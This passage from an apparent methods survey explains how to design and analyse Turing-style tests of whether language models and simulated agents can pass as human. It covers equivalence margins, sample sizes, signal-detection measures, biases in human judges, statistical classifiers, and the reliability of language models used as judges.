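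The margin should depend on the intended use. A trainee doctor may learn just as much from a simulated patient that judges can recognise 60 per cent of the time, while a study of online impostors might need a tighter limit. For models that label texts, *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead sets the margin at a fraction, such as half, of the variation among human labellers. This avoids an arbitrary number, but it makes the test easier to pass when the humans vary more.

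Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the invented example, this margin is 10.2 points for 100 verdicts and 6.1 for 400. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that such a figure only rules out larger effects. It does not establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand how large an effect would matter.

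Published Turing-style tests look weaker by this standard. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish, using ChatGPT 5.2 with a prompt it had written itself. They decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 gave the lowest confidence rating, which counted as undecided. The model passed, but with so few judges the test had only about a one in five chance of detecting an accuracy of 60 per cent.

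The table gives intervals for this test and for Jones and Bergen's three-party games, calculated from the published results. The calculation treats verdicts as independent and counts an undecided verdict as half right.

| Machine | Test | Judges correct | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes, both groups | 27% | 23–32% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes, Prolific | 35% | 29–42% |
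| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes, students | 55% | 47–63% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 5 minutes, Prolific | 58% | 49–67% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% | 34–47% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 44% | 38–51% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Finnish, no time limit | 51% | 38–65% |

The judges were not significantly better than chance in any row, but none of the intervals lies entirely between 40 and 60 per cent. Nobody had set that margin for these tests, and a looser one may suit some purposes. If the margin were 35 to 65 per cent, Llama 3.1 would pass with the students and in the 15-minute games.

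### How many verdicts, and from how many judges

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that judges are really right 60 per cent of the time, a researcher needs about 194 independent verdicts:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx 194$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection, known as power. The square roots measure how much single verdicts vary when true accuracy is 50 or 60 per cent. Detecting an accuracy of 75 per cent takes only 29 verdicts, but detecting 55 per cent takes about 783. Showing equivalence within 10 points with the same power takes about 214 verdicts if true accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, and more if it isn't.

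Several verdicts from one judge are not independent. A judge who knows a good trick for exposing language models may be right in every game, and one who thinks that only people make typos may be consistently wrong. If 50 judges give four verdicts each, and any two verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 verdicts carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or 105, independent ones. Earlier games can also influence later ones. Rahimov and colleagues point out that a judge who has caught one machine may expect the next to behave the same way, and so miss a different model.

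The simplest remedy is to take one verdict from each judge, as Jones and Bergen did in 2024 and Temtsin and colleagues did in New Zealand. In the 2026 five-minute games, each judge gave four verdicts but only one on GPT-4.5 with the persona, so the 254 verdicts on it came from 254 different people. When judges give several verdicts on the same machine, researchers can average each judge's verdicts first, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between judges.

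Even when each judge gives only one verdict, several judges may see the same conversation or text. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected one judgement from each of 1,920 people, but there were only 120 pairs of human and GPT-5 texts, so 16 people judged each pair. One odd human text could mislead all 16, so the researchers calculated scores separately for each pair.

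### Separating ability from suspicion

In a two-party test, a machine's score can depend heavily on how suspicious the judges are. Suppose a trusting panel calls 80 per cent of people and 60 per cent of machines human, while a suspicious panel calls 40 per cent of people and 20 per cent of machines human. The machines score three times as high with the trusting panel, but if each panel meets equal numbers of people and machines, both panels are right 60 per cent of the time.

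Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well judges separate the two sources. The criterion, c, measures which answer they lean towards. If H is the share of people that judges call human (hits) and F the share of machines that they call human (false alarms), then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50 per cent at zero. Like TrueSkill, this method assumes that impressions vary from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. Both panels have a d′ of 0.59, so they are equally good at the task. The trusting panel's criterion is −0.55, a leaning towards "human", and the suspicious panel's is +0.55.

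In the 2024 two-party test, judges' ability to tell real people from GPT-4 works out to a d′ of 0.34, compared with 1.21 for ELIZA. Judges took GPT-4 for human in more than half of its games, but they could still tell it apart from real people slightly better than chance.

In a two-choice task, the judge sees both sources and may favour one position. Zhao and colleagues therefore count an answer of "first" as a hit when the target, such as the human text, came first, and as a false alarm when it came second. If judges favour neither position, 60 per cent correct means a hit rate (H) of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.40, which gives a d′ of 0.253 + 0.253, or 0.51. For 75 per cent correct, d′ is 0.674 + 0.674, or 1.35. Many textbooks divide these figures by √2, giving 0.36 and 0.95, because comparing two items is easier than judging one alone. Researchers should report which version they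 use.

Sociologists who study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group often use the identification ratio:

$$IR=\frac{\text{correct}-\text{incorrect}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}+\text{undecided}}$$

The score is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. It is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 at chance and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The Finnish judges scored (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03. Judges can say they don't know, but very different panels can get the same score. A panel with 60 correct and 40 incorrect verdicts scores 0.2, and so does one with 20 correct, none incorrect and 80 undecided. Researchers should therefore publish all three counts.

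### When a machine wins too often

If judges could not distinguish a machine from a person, they would choose each about half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person in 73 per cent of games, which gives a d′ of about −1.2. The minus sign means judges detected a difference but mislabelled it. Anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73 per cent of the time. A rule that only requires judges to be no better than chance would count this result as a pass, but a margin with both a lower and an upper limit would not.

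A machine can score above 50 per cent in a well-run test, because judges can have wrong or outdated ideas about how machines write. Rahimov and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a machine should never do so and that such a score reveals a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen accept that a score far above 50 per cent might count as failing a test of indistinguishability, but reply that people also differ, so judges comparing two real people might well choose one of them more often.

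An individual person could score above 50 per cent, but if people were paired at random with one another, their average score would have to be 50 per cent. A simulated population whose members all won 73 per cent of their games against real people, as GPT-4.5 did, would therefore differ noticeably from a real population. GPT-4.5's score is good evidence that it could pass as human in a short chat, but also evidence that it did not behave like the people it was compared with.

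Judges can average 50 per cent accuracy even when there are detectable differences. If half the judges are right 75 per cent of the time and the other half 25 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent. Something similar may have happened in Finland, where judges who relied on language were right less than half the time, while those who probed for the known limits of language models were right more than half the time.

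### 70 per cent, 50 per cent or a human baseline

Turing's remark about a 70 per cent chance of correct identification was a prediction, made several pages after he set out his criterion. Some people treat it as the pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of judges. On this basis, the organisers of a 2014 event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Temtsin and colleagues call this a misreading. Thirty per cent is also a very low bar, since ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games with the Prolific judges of 2026, only two wins short of it.

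A pass mark of 50 per cent makes sense in a three-party test but, as Giunti points out, not in a two-party test. If judges call the machine human half the time but real people 75 per cent of the time, they can tell the difference. Fixed marks can also be unfair to people. The average human player in the 2012 BotPrize would have failed its 50 per cent mark.

In a two-party test, the machine should therefore match the human baseline, which is the score of real people under the same conditions. Testing for this takes many more verdicts because both scores are uncertain. Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 388 verdicts on machines and another 388 on people. The 2024 test had about 100 of each. People scored 13 points higher than GPT-4, but the 95 per cent interval for this gap runs from roughly zero to 26 points.

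Turing's own criterion also uses a human baseline, the man-woman game. Interrogators in Temtsin and colleagues' version of that game were right 43 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 59. The interval includes 50, so the data do not show that the baseline differs from chance. Temtsin and colleagues still recommend running the man-woman game because it is closer to what Turing proposed. The choice of baseline made no difference for GPT-4-Turbo, because all but one of the interrogators recognised it.

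### What to preregister

Preregistering a test means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should name the model, its exact prompt and the weak system that judges must be able to recognise. It should also describe the human partners and their instructions, and set the pass mark, the margin, the number of judges and when the test stops. After trying many prompts in 2023, Jones and Bergen planned to preregister their systems and criteria.

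The plan should also cover which verdict counts if judges give several, how undecided answers are treated, and when games are excluded. Exclusion rules matter most when there are few games. Temtsin and colleagues left out 10 of their 84 games, two because of server trouble and eight because participants had misunderstood their roles. These are good reasons, but a researcher who chose reasons for exclusion after seeing the verdicts could shift the result.

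A pass rule can be preregistered and still be weak. The 2026 three-party study and the Finnish study both preregistered rules that let a machine pass if the judges' accuracy was not significantly above chance, or not significantly different from it. A better plan has three outcomes. The machine passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses a limit of the margin, the test is inconclusive and the researcher needs more judges.

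## How human judges go wrong

A test with enough judges and a margin set in advance can still mislead if the judges look for the wrong things. Two judges may notice the same spelling mistake in a reply and draw opposite conclusions from it. Some errors come from carelessness, but attentive judges also go wrong because they have mistaken ideas about machines or know too little about the people the machine imitates.

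### Untrained judges and old ideas about machines

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website, whether a person or a machine had written each of five short texts. The texts were stories, news articles or recipes. Judges were right 57.9 per cent of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent, no better than guessing, when it was the newer GPT-3. In the GPT-3 groups, they called about two-thirds of the texts human, although only half were.

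The judges hardly agreed with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, was between 0 and 0.05 for the GPT-3 groups. In a sample of 150 explanations, comments on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. Some judges treated spelling errors as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine.

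Another judge read a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and decided that a person must have written it because a machine would not understand such a wish. This resembles the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program's output, named after the 1960s chatbot. A simulated agent can gain credit for saying it misses its family, although any language model can produce that sentence. It is more useful to check whether the wish affects what the agent does next.

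Crowdworkers who earn 1.25 dollars for a task also have a reason to hurry. Across all their experiments, Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6 per cent of participants, mostly for explanations that were vague, copied from the text or at odds with the rating. All of these workers had good records on the site, and without the explanations their ratings would have looked like anyone else's. Removing them did not solve the problem, because the remaining judges were still guessing.

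### The Finnish test

The three-party test by Segersven and Henttonen suggests that regular use of language models does not correct people's wrong ideas about them. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the test and 55 used language models at least monthly. The researchers expected these judges to catch ChatGPT 5.2 more often than Americans had caught earlier models, because training data contain relatively little Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language.

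The test ran online in May 2026. Each participant judged one pair of partners while answering another judge's questions. After every question, the judge saw both replies, chose which partner they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges asked at least three questions and about five on average.

To limit their own influence on the model's performance, the researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. The suggested prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. This persona is close to the one Jones and Bergen had found by trial and error. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's reply.

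The final verdicts (17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided) gave an identification ratio of 0.03. If a right verdict counts as 1, an undecided one as 0 and a wrong one as −1, the standard deviation is 0.97. The 95 per cent confidence interval is then

$$0.03\pm 2.03\times\frac{0.97}{\sqrt{36}}=0.03\pm 0.33$$

or from −0.30 to 0.36, so the ratio says little about how well Finns in general can spot the model. The judges' reasons are more informative. Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 assessments, one for each question, by what the judge had relied on.

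| What the judge relied on | Assessments | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Displays of a self, such as memories, tastes or feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Technical probing of what language models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier replies | 9 | −0.11 |

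Half of the judges looked first at language, which misled them. Sixteen judges explicitly treated colloquial Finnish as a sign that a partner was human. They did so in 23 assessments and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked both partners what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The first said, in casual Finnish, not to worry so much about what others think. The second recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, and did not mention the advice.

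The other strategies need more caution. The significance tests compare each strategy with all the remaining assessments. For technical probing, the p-value is 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The paper's text correctly calls this result a trend, but one of its tables describes it as significant. For displays of a self, the p-value is 0.043, just below the limit, but with five strategies to test, one such result could easily be luck. This strategy also looks better because the assessments it is compared with include the misleading judgements about language. The result for language is much firmer, with a p-value below 0.001.

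Sorting the reasons was also a matter of judgement. The two researchers coded every assessment separately and agreed on 61 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, compares this with the roughly 28 per cent on which they would have agreed by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.61-0.28}{1-0.28}\approx 0.46$$

That is only moderate agreement, and the coders settled the other 69 cases by discussion. A different pair might have put quite a few assessments in different rows of the table. The count of judges who trusted colloquial Finnish is more reliable, because those judges named the cue themselves.

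### Judges who know the group

Language usually gives away a human impostor. Segersven and Henttonen note that it has been the most accurate clue in the sociological imitation game, a research method that Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed at Cardiff University. The judge and one respondent belong to the same social group, while the other respondent pretends to belong to it (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2019, *Groups and Individuals*). For example, a woman might question another woman and a man pretending to be a woman. The judge makes up the questions, so members of the group decide what a real member ought to know.

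The method grew out of Collins's years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. According to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, he became so immersed in their language that he could essentially pass as one of them. Collins and Evans call this fluency interactional expertise, the ability to talk like a practitioner without being able to do the work. In their best-known experiment, judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. The researchers, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), explain that the colour-blind people had spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour.

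Passing therefore depends on the judge and the group as well as on the imitator. Outsiders have little chance to learn how a closed group talks. Pretending is easier in a varied group, where many different answers sound genuine. The judge has to know what separates members from everyone else. If a simulated nurse passes before a panel without any nurses, the panel may not have known what to ask.

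In a pilot study by Segersven and Arminen (2025), *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, rock climbers questioned a fellow climber and ChatGPT-4, which posed as one. The model passed in several areas but fell short on bodily experience. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, by Segersven and Mannila, adds that it was convincing on climbing jargon and facts, but not on fear or the discipline of training. A judge who had never climbed might have been satisfied with the jargon. ChatGPT-4 is now old, and a newer model may describe fear better. In the Finnish test, evidence of physical experience gave judges no advantage, but they used it only 14 times and shared no activity as specific as climbing.

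Insiders can also pool their knowledge. Evans and colleagues ran 84 games about gender, some with single players and some with teams of two or three. Pretenders did worse when teams wrote the questions and the genuine answers. The researchers had expected this, since a team can drop a weak question and has to agree on an answer that reflects shared experience. But in tests of simulations, a team's agreed answer is likely to be more typical than the answers its members would give alone, so an agent no more unusual than many real people could look odd beside it.

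### Judging the source instead of the answer

People's guesses about who wrote an answer are related to their opinions of it. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected responses to dilemmas from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models. One dilemma asked whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Another 230 people then guessed whether each response came from a human or an AI, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with the response.

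Judges were right 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer one, which was wordier and tended to repeat the question. In a third version, the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors. Accuracy fell, to below 60 per cent for dilemmas like the footbridge, but stayed above chance. Judges still treated typing errors as a sign of a person, although they were now about as common in the machine's answers as in the human ones.

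Judges agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. Yet in moral dilemmas like the footbridge problem, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with people's. Garcia and colleagues conclude that judges are biased against AI and tend to assume that machine answers they like came from people.

Believing that a machine wrote an answer could plausibly bias judges against it, but these judges chose the labels themselves, so they may instead have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they found it cold. Researchers could separate the two explanations by attaching "human" and "AI" labels at random. Until they do, they should either have different judges rate quality and guess authorship, or ask about quality first.

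In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and Fernandes, 2024), American adults compared moral judgements by people and by GPT-4 before they knew that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When they then had to identify the source, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers seemed superior. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style and points out that the human answers came from undergraduates. Hiding the source keeps prejudice against machines out of the ratings, but judges can still favour polished prose.

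### Practice and experience

Brief training helps only a little. Clark and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 50 per cent to 52 with written instructions, 53 with three pairs of human and machine texts, and 55 with three examples that had explained answers. Only the last improvement was statistically significant. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, still cites the 55 per cent as evidence that training does not enable people to tell human and machine text apart reliably.

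Longer practice has worked better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had been right, but got no advice on what to look for. They averaged 65.1 per cent correct, compared with 55.4 per cent for those without feedback. The feedback group's odds of being right rose by about 5 per cent with each pair, so by the end they were doing better than their average.

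Feedback also weakened the mistaken belief that the more readable text must be the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when participants found the human text easier to read, compared with about three times as high with feedback. Participants without feedback were least accurate at the top of the confidence scale, where they were wrong more often than right. Weighting their verdicts by confidence would therefore have made the panel less accurate.

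The most accurate judges so far had no training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles and machine-written counterparts. The four who did not use language models for writing flagged 56.7 per cent of the machine's articles as machine-written, but also 51.7 per cent of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. The five who often wrote with language models flagged 92.7 per cent of the machine's articles and 4.0 per cent of the human ones. The majority verdict of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

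Nine people is a very small sample, and the researchers looked for experienced users only after one had done almost perfectly. But the four they then recruited did about as well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. One of the five trusted informal writing, as the Finnish judges did. This reader caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, and none after the researchers had made its articles more humanlike, but the other four outvoted these mistakes.

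Milička and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who used AI more often were no more accurate. Using a chatbot for recipes probably teaches people less about its prose than editing that prose every day, and a 100-word text gives a reader less evidence than an article. Both studies used models from 2024, so the cues their judges learned may be out of date.

Recognising machine-written text is also a different skill from judging whether a character behaves believably. Russell and colleagues' experts recognised words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". A reader with that skill could identify a simulated nurse by her vocabulary without being able to tell whether she behaves towards patients as a real nurse would. Such readers suit a study of online impostors, but experienced nurses are a better choice for judging a training exercise.

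### Making judgements less subjective

Judges who are asked only "How believable is this?" each apply their own standards. An anchored question names the situation and describes what the points on the scale mean. For a simulated patient's reply, 1 could mean that the reply contradicts the case notes, 3 that it fits the notes but almost any patient might have said it, and 5 that it fits this patient's history and this moment in the consultation. Clark and colleagues warn that pointing judges to particular features can narrow what they look for, so the form should also ask whether anything else seemed odd.

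Side-by-side comparison also helps, as people in an earlier study cited by Milička and colleagues were more accurate with pairs than with single texts. But pairs do not correct a false belief, since the Finnish judges kept theirs despite seeing pairs throughout. A practice round with feedback can correct one, provided its texts do not reappear in the test. Judges should also come from the group the agents represent and write at least some of the questions.

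Researchers can measure agreement only if several judges see the same material, which is not possible in a live conversation. Evans and colleagues therefore send transcripts of finished games to new judges from the same group. Low agreement suggests that judges are applying different standards, in which case their average rating means little. High agreement does not prove accuracy, though, because judges may all make the same mistake. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy.

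Judges should record a reason with every verdict. Two people should then sort the reasons without knowing which verdicts were right, and report how often they agreed. Some judges will decide first and find a reason afterwards, but even imperfect records exposed the mistake that many of the Finnish judges shared.

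## When judges see no difference: absent or overlooked

In the Finnish test, judges did no better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that the score alone cannot show whether the model imitated people well or the judges were poor at spotting imitation. If simulated and real behaviour are alike, even a perfect judge could not tell them apart, but any differences that judges overlook remain in the simulation and may affect its results.

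Zhao and colleagues call it a failure of encoding when the texts contain almost no information about who wrote them, and a failure of readout when the information is there but the judge does not use it. Both lead to a score near chance, so a panel of judges cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues also looked for the information with a statistical classifier, and had language models judge the same texts that people judged.

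### Answers to short social stories

The texts were answers to the Strange Stories, a psychological test of how well people understand what others are thinking. Each story describes a social situation, such as a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about what a character thinks or does. People and GPT-4 answered eight stories, and people and GPT-5 did the same for a second series of experiments. The researchers kept only answers that earned full marks, so a judge could not identify the source from a mistake in reasoning. They paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story.

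Altogether, 3,824 people judged one pair each. Half had to pick the human answer and half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the same pairs as often as people did.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which estimates the chance that the first answer in a pair is the human one:

$$P(\text{human first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1\Delta_1+\dots+w_{12}\Delta_{12})}}$$

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one of 12 features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation or repetition. The weight w measures how strongly that feature indicates one source, and b is a constant. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and the judges' sensitivity (d′), which is 0 for guessing and negative when judges are systematically wrong. In each row, the model judge is the same model that wrote the answers.

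| Machine answers from | Classifier | People, picking the AI answer | People, picking the human answer | Model, picking the AI answer | Model, picking the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.3% | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 0.77 | 0.27 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-5's answers were somewhat closer to people's than GPT-4's had been, since the classifier made more mistakes. Human judges' performance fell much more, and those who had to pick the human answer did only slightly better than chance. A simple formula still identified the source more than nine times out of ten, so the difference had not disappeared. GPT-5 also detected it as a judge, with d′ scores of about 2. These are close to the maximum, because with only eight judgements per task for each pair, the correction for perfect scores limits d′ to about 2.56.

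To see why people missed the difference, the researchers fitted the same kind of regression to the judges' choices and compared its weights with the classifier's, using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that judges relied on the features that separate the texts, in the right direction and proportions. In the two tasks, the judges scored 0.78 and 0.70 with GPT-4's answers but 0.62 and 0.35 with GPT-5's. They still treated longer answers as machine-written, although GPT-5's answers no longer differed from people's in length. GPT-5's answers could now be identified by their denser punctuation and lack of typing errors, but most judges made little use of either clue. Frequent chatbot users did use these clues when picking the AI answer, which supports Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the other judges were applying an outdated rule.

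The study does not show how detectable GPT-5 would be when imitating a person, because the researchers never asked the models to do so. Prompting for typing errors and fewer commas might remove much of what the classifier used. The classifier also learned from labelled answers to these eight stories, whereas each person judged a single pair without feedback.

High accuracy proves that two sets of texts differ, but accuracy near 50 per cent would only mean that this classifier found no difference in these 12 features. Zhao and colleagues took the features from clues that human and model judges mentioned in their explanations, so the classifier could easily miss a difference that no judge had mentioned.

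### Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

Agents in a simulated social network have a harder task because they are meant to write as particular users would. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, gave nine open-weight models real messages from X, Bluesky and a political forum on Reddit. For each message, the model wrote a one-sentence reply in the style of a real user who had replied to it. The researchers had 20 real replies from each of 250 users on X and 492 on Reddit. On Bluesky, each of the 59 "users" was a cluster of similar accounts.

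Pagan and colleagues used a classifier instead of human judges. They built it on BERT, an older kind of language model well suited to sorting texts, and trained it on equal numbers of human and machine replies. When the machine replies were generated with the usual method, in which the prompt includes a persona describing the user, the classifier's accuracy on replies it had not seen was always at least 85 per cent.

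The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect. They compared five set-ups, each adding to the one before: a plain prompt, the persona, ten of the user's own replies, relevant earlier posts by the user, and extra training on data from the platform. The sample replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and the earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Extra training made some models harder to detect and others easier. The researchers also had each model write 20 replies to every message and kept the one that a second classifier rated most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. Pagan and colleagues' summary says that detection was still 70 to 80 per cent accurate.

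The persona made almost no difference here, although a persona had doubled GPT-4.5's score with Jones and Bergen's human judges. That persona told the model how to write, while GPT-4o wrote the ones here, which mostly described a user's interests and style. A description of how someone writes seems to help less than ten examples of their writing.

At first, hashtags and emoji were clues that a reply on X was machine-written. As the replies improved, the clues changed, and in the best set-ups average word length was the strongest clue on all three platforms. Replies from these set-ups also still differed from people's in toxicity and emotional language. Two of the models that were hard for the BERT classifier to detect, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the Swiss model Apertus, were among the furthest from real users in their topics and emotions.

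Most of the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026. The one large model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, was no harder to detect than the small ones. Models without instruction tuning were harder to detect than models with it, which fits Park and colleagues' suspicion that instruction tuning made the agents in Smallville too polite.

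### Sounding human and saying what the person said

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each reply was in meaning to the user's real reply. The table gives the median cosine similarity for the usual persona prompt and for two ways of choosing among 20 replies from the best set-up.

| Replies | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Most human-looking of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
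| Closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The replies that looked most human were further from what the user had said than the replies from the simple persona prompt. Selecting replies for their meaning brought them much closer to what the user had said but did not reliably make them harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what the person said are competing goals.

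Their data support a weaker claim. The two selection methods picked the same reply 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. If the goals were opposed, the methods should agree less often than chance. Choosing the most human-looking reply also left similarity about the same as in the best set-up without selection. The clearest sign of a conflict is that the better prompts themselves lowered similarity, on Reddit from 0.25 to 0.20, but this is a small drop on a measure with known weaknesses.

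Adjusting a simulated forum until a classifier has difficulty distinguishing it from a real one does not ensure that its users hold the views of the people they represent. Researchers also cannot choose replies by how closely their meaning matches the real reply if they are simulating something that has not happened, because no real reply exists yet.

### People and classifiers on 72,191 tests

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) compared human and machine judges on a much larger scale. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks. Three tasks used language (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation) and three used vision (naming an image's main colour, listing the objects in it and moving the eyes across it). The judges, 1,916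 people and 10 AI systems, decided in 72,191 tests whether answers came from a human or a machine.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that people correctly identified 67 per cent of the human captions and 46 per cent of the machine ones. A simple classifier identified 72 and 83 per cent respectively, without seeing the images. In conversations, people correctly identified 66 per cent of the human speakers and 47 per cent of the machines, while the classifier identified 65 and 67 per cent from single sentences.

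The chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest conversational system for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier. When it talked to another AI, people took it for human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they accepted real conversations between two humans (64 per cent).

The classifier's advantage came largely from having more training examples. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the few examples that human judges had received with feedback, it kept its lead only in word association. People did better on captions, and the two were about equal on conversations. The feedback improved people's accuracy only marginally. The full classifier also lost some accuracy when the answers came from AI systems missing from its training data. It still beat people on captions and word association but was slightly less accurate than they were on conversations.

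In the eye-movement task, judges overlooked faults because they did not know what normal behaviour looks like. As a check, the researchers laid recorded eye movements over the wrong images, and judges were right only 50 per cent of the time. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the gaze stayed on one random point. People rarely watch anyone's eye movements, so their failure to spot a fault is no evidence that the movements were realistic. The same could apply to a simulated commuter's departure times, since few judges know how much real ones vary from day to day.

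### Differences that only questions reveal

In most of these tests, judges read finished conversations. Zhang and colleagues also built a mobile app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges. These judges identified GPT-3.5 every time, although readers of finished conversations had found it one of the better imitators. Other conditions had also changed: judges chose the topics, people typed on phones, and GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed itself by refusing to answer a question on the grounds that it was an AI. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, judges made mistakes but became more accurate as the conversation went on.

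An agent can differ from a real person in ways that the texts do not show. Zhao and colleagues' distinction concerns the behaviour that the researcher has collected, and a classifier can only detect differences that appear in that sample. If an agent goes wrong only when someone contradicts it, and nobody in the sample does, its replies may be identical to a real person's. Before concluding that two sources do not differ, a researcher should collect behaviour from the situations most likely to reveal a difference.

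### Language models as judges

A model judge costs little and can read every line of a long simulation, and GPT-5's scores suggest that it may detect differences that people miss. But GPT-4's results in the same study are a reason for caution. It did better than chance when asked to pick the AI answer (d′ = 0.79), but was wrong far more often than right when asked to pick the human one (d′ = −1.11).

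GPT-4 seems to have picked the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI answer or the human one. Because its own answers were usually longer than people's, this led to correct choices in the first task and wrong choices in the second. A researcher who had asked only for the AI answer would have thought GPT-4 was a passable judge. GPT-4 also favoured whichever answer came first. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should therefore ask both questions and show each pair in both orders.

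GPT-5 did equally well in both tasks and showed little sign of favouring a position. However, it was judging answers written by GPT-5, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether it would recognise another model's answers as easily. A judge may have an advantage with text from its own kind of system. In the word association task, for instance, a classifier built on Word2Vec, an older program for representing words as numbers, recognised Word2Vec's associations almost perfectly.

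GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its choices. Each explanation mentioned features that GPT-5 had probably used, but often reversed their meaning. For example, GPT-5 described a detailed, analytical answer as typical of AI, but when choosing, it treated detail and analytical tone as signs of a person. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the match between its explanations and its choices was only 0.30, lower than the match for people. A researcher who wants to know how simulated behaviour differs from real behaviour should therefore measure the features directly rather than rely on a model judge's reasons.

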